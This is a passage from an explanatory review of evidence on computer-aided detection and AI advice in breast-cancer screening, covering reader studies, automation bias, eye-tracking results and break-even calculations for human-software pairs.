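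| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 |
| Two readers | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 |
| One reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 |

Gromet concluded that CAD made a single reader more sensitive, with few extra recalls. A single reader using CAD had a significantly lower recall rate than double reading, and the small difference in sensitivity was not significant.

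The rise in sensitivity from 81.4% to 90.4% is weaker evidence for CAD than it looks, because most of it came from a drop in known missed cancers and little from extra cancers found. A rise that large should mean about 11% more cancers found among similar women, but the detection rate in the last column rose by only 2%. Dividing cancers found by sensitivity gives the total of found and known missed cancers, which was about 5.1 per 1,000 in the double-reading years and 4.6 in the CAD years. Known missed cancers fell from about 0.9 to 0.4 per 1,000.

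Several things could explain that drop. The women in the later years may have had fewer cancers, perhaps because double reading had already found some of the slow-growing ones. Or the practice may have had less time to learn of cancers that appeared after a clear result. Azavedo and colleagues could not establish how long the follow-up was, and they rated the study as low quality. As in the sequential-reading studies, the first reader's results are also an imperfect measure of unaided reading, because she expects help.

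In *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, Taylor and Potts (2008) pooled 10 studies that compared a single reader with and without CAD, and 17 that compared one reader with two. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the odds ratios, relative to a single unaided reader.

| | Finding a cancer | Recalling a woman |
|---|---|---|
| One reader with CAD | 0.96–1.13 | 1.09–1.12 |
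| Two readers with arbitration | 1.02–1.15 | 0.92–0.96 |

For a clinic that recalls 10% of women, these ratios mean roughly eight to eleven more recalls per 1,000 with CAD and four to seven fewer with arbitration. For detection, the interval for double reading excludes 1 and the interval for CAD does not, but they overlap so much that CAD could be nearly as good. A human second reader's clearer advantage is in recall, because arbitration can cancel a colleague's unnecessary recall and a CAD prompt under the original labelling cannot.

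Taylor and Potts saw strong grounds for preferring double reading with arbitration. They also reported that the effect on recall varied considerably between studies, so the effect in a particular clinic is harder to predict than the narrow intervals in the last column suggest.

### How the English and American results can both be right

CADET II showed that one reader with CAD roughly matched two readers. It had no group of women whose films went to one unaided reader, so it did not measure how much CAD added to the first reader. If a second reader added very little in these centres, CAD did too, and the result does not conflict with the American ones.

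Suppose instead that a second reader finds 8% more cancers, as in the Spanish programme that compared double and single reading. One unaided reader in the English trial would then have found about 184 cancers, and CAD would have added 14, or one for every 2,000 women. American radiologists find about four cancers per 1,000, so an 8% gain would add about 0.3 per 1,000. The Pittsburgh study was too small to rule out a gain of that size. Even the detection rates in Lehman and colleagues' study could not rule it out, because the odds ratio of 0.99 had an interval from 0.84 to 1.15.

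Their sensitivity figures are harder to reconcile with an 8% gain, because they allow for an improvement of only about one point. If CAD did help the English readers that much, the setting probably mattered. An American radiologist who recalls one woman in ten has already sent many doubtful cases for further tests, which may leave fewer cancers for a prompt to catch than in a programme that recalls one in 25. Readers in a trial may also follow the instructions more closely than readers in routine practice.

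Experience is a less convincing explanation. The English readers and Gromet's were all highly practised, but in the Pittsburgh reanalysis it was the low-volume readers who appeared to benefit. Film does not explain the difference, because CADET II and both of Fenton's facility studies used it.

The English result supports using CAD to save a reader's time in a service with two readers, if the service can accept some extra recalls. It gives much less support to adding CAD to a single reader to find more cancers. Azavedo and colleagues were more cautious. They screened 1,049 abstracts, found only one study of adequate quality, CADET II, and judged the evidence insufficient to say that one reader with CAD was as accurate as two.

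### Did CAD make radiologists miss cancers?

The most worrying American result comes from part of the study by Lehman and colleagues, in which 107 radiologists read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Because this analysis compared radiologists with themselves, the difference can't be due to weaker readers working at the clinics with CAD. If the effect was real, then in a group of 10,000 women with 50 cancers, radiologists would miss about three more cancers with CAD than without it.

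Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup analysis. There are many ways to divide the data from a large study, and some will show a difference by chance. The upper end of the interval, 0.97, is also very close to no effect.

The comparison was also lopsided, because the 107 radiologists read 337,572 mammograms with CAD and only 45,990 without. Half of them used CAD for at least 93% of their readings. At the study's overall rate of five cancers per 1,000, the readings without CAD would have included about 230 cancers, of which the radiologists missed about 24. At the sensitivity they had with CAD, they would have missed about 39, so the difference amounts to about 15 cancers.

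These radiologists worked at some sites that had CAD and others that did not, so the patients and clinics could differ even when the radiologist was the same. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for age, race and time since the last mammogram, but other differences between the sites could account for 15 cancers. The radiologists also recalled slightly more healthy women when they read without CAD, and being more willing to recall would have raised their sensitivity a little.

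Other results from the same study were also worse with CAD. Interval cancers were more common after readings with CAD, at 0.76 per 1,000 compared with 0.62 without it, though the difference was not significant. An ROC analysis found significantly lower accuracy with CAD, and sensitivity of 84.9% with it and 89.3% without, a gap twice as wide as in the main analysis. These figures all come from overlapping sets of readings, so they do not independently confirm one another. In both of Fenton's facility studies, however, estimated sensitivity was slightly higher with CAD.

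A real loss of sensitivity is therefore possible but unproven. Lehman and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism, citing an earlier laboratory study in which readers were less likely to flag a visible lesion when the software had not marked it.

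## What do readers do when the software misses a cancer?

When the software misses a cancer, readers become more likely to miss it too. Laboratory studies have found this with both the film-era ImageChecker and current AI, but their estimates of the drop in sensitivity range from about two percentage points to more than 30. Relying on the software is partly reasonable, because cancer is less likely when it flags nothing.

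In 2006, Stephen Taplin, Carolyn Rutter and Lehman published the laboratory study of unmarked lesions that Lehman and colleagues cited. Its finding matched what a team at City University in London had discovered two years earlier, largely by accident.

### An experiment built around the software's failures

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, wanted to estimate how often readers make mistakes when CAD's output is wrong. They had data from Taylor and colleagues' laboratory trial, in which 50 British readers saw 180 cases, but CAD had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers. So they assembled a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the CAD system, ImageChecker, had missed. It had placed no prompts in nine of those 20 cases and had placed prompts only in the wrong places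 in the other 11.

Twenty readers from the original trial read the new set with CAD. The researchers didn't warn them that the software would do much worse than before, and made the set look as similar as they could to the earlier ones. The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, compared with an average of 76% with prompts in the trial. To find out whether the software had misled them or the cases were unusually hard, the team asked 19 other readers to read the same cases without CAD. Those readers recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

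The table gives the share of correct decisions for each type of case.

| Type of case | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no prompts (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with prompts (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no prompts (18) | 94% | 88% |

Of the nine cancers with no prompts, the average reader recalled about two with CAD and about four without it. The differences were statistically significant for both kinds of cancer the software missed, but not for the cancers it marked correctly.

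The readers with CAD also cleared more of the normal cases (90% against 86%), so they may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone. In the bell-curve model that fits Fenton's figures, a reader who cleared 90% of normal cases, but was as good as the unaided group at telling cancer from normal tissue, would recall about 60% of the cancers. By this rough estimate, reluctance explains about half of the fall from 68% to 52%. But CAD may also have caused the reluctance, because the improvement on normal cases was significant only where there were no prompts.

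The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, which is the study's biggest weakness. They recruited the unaided group only after seeing the first group's surprising results. Qualifications probably don't explain the gap, since 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The groups could still have differed in how readily they recalled women for further tests.

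The cases were also very hard. Six of the most experienced unaided readers later reviewed the cancers, knowing where each one was, and their comments suggested that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. After those six were removed, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it. For cancers with no prompts, it was 33% with CAD and 54% without it. Both differences remained significant. But the largest effect in the study comes from the five unprompted cancers that were left, and it amounts to about one more missed cancer per reader.

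Some of the unaided readers' correct recalls may also have been luck. Two of the cancers were ones that the experienced readers had trouble seeing. No reader with CAD recalled either woman, but six unaided readers recalled one and four recalled the other. They were probably worried about something harmless elsewhere in the breast, and the experiment counted their decisions as correct.

The readers who used CAD seem not to have noticed how poorly it performed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the original trial, and five said the prompts had been more useful this time because fewer were distracting.

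### The same readers with and without prompts

The original trial allows a fairer comparison, because every reader read every case both with and without CAD, in random order. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) counted the decisions that changed between the two readings.

| | Better with CAD | Worse with CAD |
|---|---|---|
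| Cancers that CAD marked correctly | 147 | 113 |
| Cancers that CAD missed | 73 | 89 |

Readers change their minds about mammograms even without software, so many of these changes are noise. But the balance of gains and losses depended on whether CAD had been right, and the difference was statistically significant. With 50 readers and 60 cancers, the table works out to a gain of about 1.5 percentage points on cancers CAD marked and a loss of about two points on those it missed. The 422 changed decisions left a net gain of only 18, which is why the trial found no average effect.

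A loss of two points is far smaller than the losses in the 2004 experiment, and the trial that found it was better designed. The later set of cases also had many more cancers with no prompts at all, and the effect was largest for those cancers. The trial suggests that the 2004 percentages should not be applied to every cancer that CAD misses.

Readers can also recall a patient who has cancer because of the wrong part of the image, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, checked 2,889 of the trial's paper reports to see which part each reader had marked. They focused on 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. In about 13.5% of the recalls, the reader had not identified the cancer as the suspicious area. Readers identified a cancerous area as suspicious 2.0 percentage points more often when CAD had correctly prompted it, and 3.7 points less often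 when CAD had not. Both changes were significant, but they cancelled out on average because CAD had correctly prompted 48 of the 82 cancerous areas but not the other 34. Alberdi and colleagues cite Taplin's study as further support for the link between missing prompts and missed cancers.

The average could also hide differences between readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) looked for these differences in the same trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. They scored each reader's unaided ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which gives 0 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect reader. They defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. Then they fitted statistical models to estimate the chance of a recall, with and without prompts, for every combination of ability and difficulty.

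CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less discriminating readers on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). It lowered the sensitivity of the six most discriminating readers on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7), which is about two more missed cancers per reader. The software marked only four of the 15 difficult cancers, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones.

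The analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers were looking for patterns rather than testing a specific prediction. They chose the cutoffs between better and worse readers, and between easy and difficult cancers, after seeing where the effect of CAD appeared to change. A confidence interval makes a result look more certain than it is when the same data helped to choose the groups.

Another problem is that Povyakalo and colleagues chose the six best readers by their unaided results and then measured how far those results fell with CAD. Some of the six had probably been lucky in the unaided reading, and that luck wouldn't carry over to the reading with CAD. They had found 40% of the difficult cancers unaided, compared with 31% for all 50 readers. If that lead was entirely luck, their sensitivity would have dropped by about ten points even if CAD had no effect. The researchers thought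 this explanation unlikely because readers' ability scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity.

The 2008 study avoided the problem by ranking readers on both readings together, and it still found that the best 10–20% did worse with CAD on some moderately difficult features. But CAD had correctly prompted those features. Strong readers may therefore really do worse with CAD, but for a reason other than missing prompts. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that prompts might distract these readers, or that they see so many false prompts that they become less suspicious of a doubtful area once the software has marked it.

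### Wrong advice from newer AI

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues, who tested what happens when AI gives a whole diagnosis instead of a mark. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings. For each mammogram, they also saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. This category was right for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and deliberately wrong for 12 of the other 40.

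Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category almost 80% of the time when the supposed AI was right and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. There were only five of them, so the 45.5% figure comes from 60 readings.

These drops are not directly comparable with the CAD results. The wrong suggestion named a specific alternative, which probably influences readers more than a missing mark does. The comparison is also between mammograms with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. Choosing the wrong category also does not always mean missing a cancer.

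*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the original question by using a commercial AI product and mistakes it had really made. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later. Cameras tracked their eyes. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 normal cases.

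On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from 10 of the 14 cancers to between 5 and 6. But on the normal cases that the AI wrongly flagged, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The false alarms seem to have made the readers less suspicious.

One likely reason is that each prompt carried a score from 0 to 100 and appeared at any score of 10 or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram that ten readers read with and without AI. Without AI, six of them marked a harmless area for recall. The AI put three prompts on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10, and only two readers then marked anything. Readers may have found a low score reassuring, much as they would a missing prompt.

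The order of the readings is a more serious problem. All ten readers read the cases without AI first. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose in the second reading, but anything that made the readers less willing to recall women the second time would have had the same effect. A group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown how much of the change was due to the software. The cases were also very different from those in ordinary practice, because two-thirds were cancers and the AI missed over a third of those cancers. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience with AI, so they had not had time to learn when to trust it.

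Other studies of AI advice have found smaller effects. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in 65 of 180 cases (36%). *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) describes an online experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images. Wrong AI advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7%, although the experts did better overall with AI.

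#### A study in which readers distrusted the AI

The best evidence against a general tendency to defer to AI is a French study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026). Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, and saw marks from a first reader, either an AI system or another radiologist. When the first reader was wrong, the odds that the second reader reached the right decision were about twice as high if the marks came from the AI. Telling the second readers whether the AI or a radiologist had made the marks raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

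This mostly reflects false alarms. Across AI and human first readers, the second readers overturned 193 of 394 false alarms but caught only 20 of 52 missed cancers. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked and none that a radiologist had marked. Before the study, they were given a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, and the AI did raise more false alarms than the human first readers. They were right to be sceptical of its marks, but their scepticism does not show that they searched harder where it had marked nothing.

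Taib's readers also coped well with false alarms, but less experienced readers may not. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, a study of nine readers and 20 brain scans, found that when AI wrongly marked a normal blood vessel, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in seven of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI.

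Experience seems to protect readers better against the software's false alarms than against the cancers it misses. A prompt shows an expert where to look, and she can then judge the area, but she gets no cue when the software misses something.

The effect could be larger or smaller in a clinic. Cancers are rare there, and people tend to miss rare targets more often. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites experiments by Kunar and colleagues in which accurate CAD reduced this tendency, while inaccurate CAD led to over-reliance and more missed cancers. But a clinic's software should miss a much smaller share of cancers than the software in these tests did, so it would mislead readers less often. The net effect depends on how many cancers readers miss because of the software, compared with how many its prompts help them find.

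### Looking less, or seeing and dismissing

How to prevent an omission error depends on whether it comes from a poor search or from false reassurance. The labelling rule that readers finish their own search first might prevent a poor search, but it would not stop them from changing their minds afterwards.

The 2005 study by Alberdi and colleagues gives direct evidence that the absence of a prompt can reassure readers. During about a month of observation, readers described their thinking aloud, and some used the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall a woman. They also formed an idea of what the software usually marked and interpreted its output accordingly. The researchers found no evidence, in the trial or in the 2004 experiment, that readers were also paying less attention, but they had not tracked eye movements and could easily have missed a drop in attention.

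The experiment by Pesapane and colleagues shows that wrong AI advice can mislead radiologists even when they have searched the image adequately. When radiologists gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's, they still switched from a correct first impression to the AI's wrong answer in 61 of 180 cases (34%), almost the same rate as when they saw the AI's answer first. They had already judged these images correctly, so the advice must have changed how they interpreted them.

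The eye-tracking evidence for reduced search is less clear. Taib and colleagues measured fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Readers made 0.44 fixations per second on the cancers that the AI missed, compared with 0.47 without AI, or 11 instead of about 12 over 25 seconds. The difference was statistically significant, and Taib wrote in the paper, in a passage that Hall quotes, that "reduced search effort" had led to undetected lesions.

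But losing one fixation in 12 seems too little to explain why sensitivity fell by nearly half, unless the lost fixation was often the one that would have landed on the cancer. An average over the whole mammogram can't show whether readers looked at the cancer and still cleared the woman, which would be an error of interpretation, or never looked at it, which would be an error of search.

The same study found shorter fixations with AI, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The abstract links the shorter fixations to false alarms, while AuntMinnie links them to missed cancers. Either way, a difference of 0.02 seconds does little to explain why readers missed so many more tumours.

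*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), a study led by Jesse Gommers, found a larger shift in attention. With AI, radiologists spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. According to Hall (2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, and the area under the ROC curve rose by 4% with AI, with no difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. Looking less at unmarked tissue was therefore associated with better accuracy on average, but it would be harmful when the cancer is in that tissue.

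Prompts do not always shorten the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small study of chest X-rays, readers took longer when the software's boxes were on the screen, and they looked longer at the lesions. The evidence for reassurance is therefore stronger than the evidence for reduced search, but both probably happen, and both could affect the same reader in one session.

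### When is it reasonable to rely on a missing prompt?

If readers do worse on cancers that the software misses, that alone does not show they are biased. Anyone who gives sensible weight to an imperfect source will sometimes be misled by it, just as someone who trusts a good weather forecast will sometimes get caught in the rain. Alberdi and colleagues argue that if the absence of a prompt is informative, telling readers to ignore it is "normatively incorrect", because it asks them to reason badly.

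If 10% of cancers and 30% of normal cases carry no prompt, a missing prompt divides the odds of cancer by three. For an average woman at screening, the chance of cancer falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 600.

The harder decisions concern women whose mammograms already look doubtful. Suppose that a reader recalls anyone whose chance of cancer is above 2%.

| Reader's own estimate | After a missing prompt | Right decision |
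|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | Clear, as before |
| 4% | 1.4% | Clear instead of recall |
| 10% | 3.6% | Recall, as before |
| 20% | 7.7% | Recall, as before |

With these numbers, a missing prompt should change the decision only when the reader's own estimate of the chance of cancer is between 2% and about 6%. A reader who clears a woman in that range because the software gave no prompt may miss a cancer, but has not made an error of reasoning. A reader who does the same after estimating a 20% chance is relying on the software too much.

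This kind of reliance also has a benefit. In the original trial, when CAD placed no prompts on a normal case, readers were about six percentage points less likely to recall it wrongly than when they read without CAD.

The factor of three is an average, and it can be badly wrong for the cases where a reader most wants help. In the analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues, the difficult cancers had no correct prompt 11 times out of 15 (73%). If the software also leaves 90% of similar-looking harmless areas unmarked, a missing prompt lowers a 10% chance of cancer only to about 8%. A reader who divided the odds by three would get 3.6%, less than half the correct figure, because she would be treating the software as an independent opinion when it tends to miss the same cancers she does.

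Readers can also end up relying too much on the software because its performance has changed. In the original trial, the software placed no prompts on one or two cancers and six to 11 normal cases in each set of 60. A third of all cases were cancers, but readers could reasonably learn that only about 15% of unprompted cases were. In the 2004 experiment, nine of the 27 unprompted cases (33%) were cancers. The readers' trust was probably sensible during the original trial but too high for the 2004 experiment.

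Something similar could happen in a clinic after an update to the AI or the X-ray machine. In an editorial on Taib's study, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues might overlook such a change once they are used to the software performing well. Readers get little feedback to correct them, because a cancer that both they and the software missed may not be found for months or years.

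None of this justifies searching less, because the calculation starts from the reader's own estimate, and she has no proper estimate for an area she has not examined. If 50 of 10,000 women have cancer and the software fails to prompt 10% of the cancers, five women with cancer would have no prompt on their mammograms. A reader who skimmed every unprompted mammogram would rely on the software most for those mammograms, including the five with cancers it had missed.

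## When does a reader do better with software than without it?

A reader does better with software if it helps her catch more problems than it causes her to miss. That depends on how many problems the software marks, whether she would have found them anyway, and how many false prompts she has to dismiss.

### The break-even point

Let *s* be the share of cancers that the software marks. Let *g* be the reader's gain in sensitivity on those cancers, and *l* her loss on the ones it misses. Suppose that without software she recalls a share *a* of the cancers it would mark and a share *b* of the others. Her sensitivity is then *s·a* + (1 − *s*)·*b*. With the software, it becomes *s*·(*a* + *g*) + (1 − *s*)·(*b* − *l*). The difference between the two is:

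change in sensitivity = *s·g* − (1 − *s*)·*l*

This is positive only if *s* is greater than *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*).

In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, readers' sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points on cancers that the AI missed, so *l* was 0.32. If *g* is 0.10, the software has to mark more than 0.32 ÷ 0.42, or about 76%, of cancers to raise overall sensitivity. Software that marked 85% would raise it by 3.7 points. Software that marked 65%, as the AI in that study did, would lower it by 4.7 points.

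Both inputs are uncertain. The loss figure comes from ten readers and 14 selected cancers, and all the readers saw the cases without AI first. The gain is assumed, and is probably too high. In the 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, unaided readers recalled 90% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, so prompts could have added at most ten percentage points. The largest gain that Povyakalo and colleagues estimated for correctly prompted cancers was 10.7 points, for one combination of reader ability and case difficulty.

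The answer changes a lot with the inputs.

| Loss on missed cancers | Gain on marked cancers | Share the software must mark |
|---|---|---|
| 32 points (Taib's study) | 5 points (assumed) | 86% |
| 32 points (Taib's study) | 10 points (assumed) | 76% |
| 25 points (2004 experiment, cancers with no prompts) | 10 points (assumed) | 71% |
| 2 points (original British trial) | 1.5 points (same trial) | 57% |

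The last row is the only one where both numbers come from the same readers and cases. The software in that trial marked about three-quarters of the cancers, well above 57%, but the formula gives a net gain of only about 0.6 points. When effects are that small, it makes little difference whether a tool is above or below the break-even point.

If readers could follow the original labelling exactly, *l* would be zero and there would be no break-even point. But a reader who gives weight to prompts will probably also give some weight to their absence, so *g* and *l* are likely to rise together.

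The formula also leaves out the effect on healthy women, which must be counted separately. False prompts can cause needless recalls, and the absence of prompts can prevent them, as it did in the British trial. Because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer, a tool could pass the break-even test and still not be worth using if it raised the false recall rate by even one percentage point.

### When the software and the reader miss the same cancers

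Two tools that mark the same share of cancers can differ greatly in how much they help a particular reader. A tool that marks only cancers she would have found anyway doesn't help her, however high its sensitivity.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies methods from reliability engineering to this problem. Engineers who add a backup component to a system need to know how often both components will fail at once. If the failures are independent, they multiply the two failure rates. If the same cases are hard for both components, they also have to add a covariance term, which measures how much the two failure rates rise and fall together from case to case.

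Suppose that a reader and a program each miss 200 of 1,000 cancers. If their misses are independent, the program will miss 20% of the cancers the reader misses, or 40. Now suppose that 800 of the cancers are easy and 200 are difficult, and that the reader and the program each miss 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the difficult ones.

| | Reader misses | Software misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
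| Independent misses, 1,000 cancers | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Shared difficulty: 800 easy cancers | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Shared difficulty: 200 difficult cancers | 120 | 120 | 72 |
| Shared difficulty: all 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 80 |

Neither error rate changes between the two versions, but shared difficulty doubles the number of cancers that both the reader and the software miss. The software could point out 160 of the reader's 200 missed cancers if their misses were independent, but only 120 with shared difficulty. If the two always missed the same cancers, it would point out none of the 200.

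The British trial suggests that CAD and its readers did tend to miss the same cancers. Povyakalo and colleagues found that the software marked 82% of the easier cancers and 27% of the difficult ones, while most readers, working alone, found 90% and 29%. The researchers' definition of difficulty partly explains the readers' gap, but not the software's. At these rates, a typical reader and the software would both have missed about 8% of the cancers if their misses had been independent. Allowing for the two levels of difficulty raises that estimate to about 14%.

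Even this calculation is too favourable, because it counts every correct prompt as a cancer found and assumes that the reader searches and judges as she would without software. Strigini and colleagues doubted both assumptions, so they built a second model with separate miss rates for the reader when the software succeeds and when it fails. The figures in their example are invented but realistic in size.

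| | Easy cancers (90%) | Difficult cancers (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Software misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses if software marks the cancer | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses if software does not | 18% | 90% |

With these figures, the reader misses 189 of every 1,000 cancers. Suppose the developers can cut the software's miss rate to a tenth, but only for one kind of cancer. Doing this for the easy cancers, which are nine times as common, would reduce the reader's misses from 189 to 187, while doing it for the difficult ones would reduce them to 171. The reader does almost as well on easy cancers without a correct prompt, so extra prompts there prevent very few misses.

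Even if the software in this example marked every cancer, the reader would miss 166 of the 1,000, because she would still dismiss some correct prompts. Average error rates are also misleading here, because the software fails most often on the cancers where its failure most raises the reader's chance of a miss. Someone who knew only the software's average miss rate and its average influence on the reader would predict 175 missed cancers instead of 189.

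This kind of model predicts the effects of small changes better than those of large ones. A big improvement in the software could make readers rely on it more, and then the miss rates in the table would no longer apply.

### Thousands of false prompts for one extra cancer

Cancer is so rare among screened women that even software that catches cancers the reader misses can give many false prompts for each one. Lehman and colleagues calculated that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, radiologists would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened and would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false prompts to do so.

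The main difficulty is that radiologists could not pick out the one prompt that mattered. If they had been able to, CAD would have been a quick way to find cancers. If dismissing a prompt took three seconds, finding the extra cancer would take between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes of a radiologist's time. A second human reader needs far more time. In the Spanish programme, second readers did about 2,600 full readings for each extra cancer.

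How hard that is depends on prevalence, the share of cases with the problem. The precision of prompts is the share that point to a real cancer. The table assumes software that correctly prompts 90% of cancers, once each, and places two false prompts per woman. These rates are close to the published figures for the ImageChecker.

| Setting | Cancers per 1,000 women | Correct prompts | False prompts | Precision |
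|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 5 | 4.5 | 2,000 | 1 in 445 |
| Higher-risk group | 50 | 45 | 2,000 | 1 in 45 |
| Laboratory test, one-third cancers | 333 | 300 | 2,000 | 1 in 8 |

The software is the same in every row. A radiologist who learned in a laboratory test that one prompt in eight was right would be far too optimistic if she expected the same in the clinic. For even one prompt in ten to be right in screening, the software would need to cut its false prompts from 2,000 to about 40 per 1,000 women while still finding 90% of the cancers.

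The same arithmetic applies to software that flags whole cases. If it flags 90% of cases with a problem and 10% of cases without one, 69% of its flags are right when one case in five has a problem, but only 4% are right when one case in 200 does.

False prompts can also affect both sides of the break-even formula. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues point out that when most prompts are false, the absence of a prompt is more informative than its presence. If the software prompts 90% of cancer cases and 70% of normal ones, a missing prompt divides the odds of cancer by three, but a prompt raises them by less than a third. A sensible reader would therefore take little notice of prompts, which keeps *g* small, and would find their absence reassuring, which makes *l* larger.

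A study described in the chapter offers some experimental support for this. Zheng and colleagues had seven radiologists read mammograms without prompts and then with four versions of CAD, each with different rates of missed cancers and false prompts. When CAD missed more cancers and gave more false prompts, the radiologists missed significantly more cancers in unprompted areas. Because both kinds of error increased, the study can't show how much of the harm came from false prompts alone.

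Developers can reduce false prompts by marking only the most suspicious areas, but the software then misses more cancers. The best balance between false prompts and missed cancers for the software alone may not be the best one for a reader using it. Sorkin and Woods had reached that conclusion about computer-assisted monitoring by 1985, according to the same chapter.

### How often the pair beats the better of the two

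CAD is one example of a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In decision tasks scored on accuracy, the pair beat the better of the two in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%).

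Comparing the pair with the better of the person or the AI alone is slightly unfair to the pair, because luck tends to inflate the higher of two measured scores. The comparison also isn't always relevant. If the law or a professional body requires a human decision, AI alone isn't an option, and the useful question is whether the person does better with AI than without it. On average people did, but the gains tended to be larger in smaller experiments, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished.

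When people chose from a set of options or gave a number, the pair did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the pair did 0.19 better. That gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Deciding whether to recall a woman is a choice from a set of options, the type of task in which the pair did worse.

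The pair's performance depended even more on whether the person or the AI was stronger alone. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Ángel Alexander Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design and AI accuracy for different tasks.

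| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A possible explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while those who are poor at it overrule the AI at the wrong times and lose some of its advantage.

By this reasoning, film-era CAD should have helped radiologists, who were much better than the software at deciding which areas mattered. It did not, and the rarity of cancer is probably one reason. Some of the pooled experiments tested people on as few as 15 images and others on as many as 500, so they can hardly have included problems as rare as one in 200. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a weak guide to any single use.

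A much larger update found the same pattern with generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the pair did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 after the researchers removed outlying experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples, so individual entries may contain errors. Still, both averages were in the same direction as in the earlier review, which included almost none of these papers.

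Dividing the work between a person and an AI system looks more promising than having both judge every case. The 2024 review describes an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI system classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person and passed the rest to the person. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. The 2024 review included only three experiments with a fixed division of labour, too few to draw a conclusion. In the 2026 update, pairs with some division of labour did significantly better, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could be responsible.

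### What determines the result in any field

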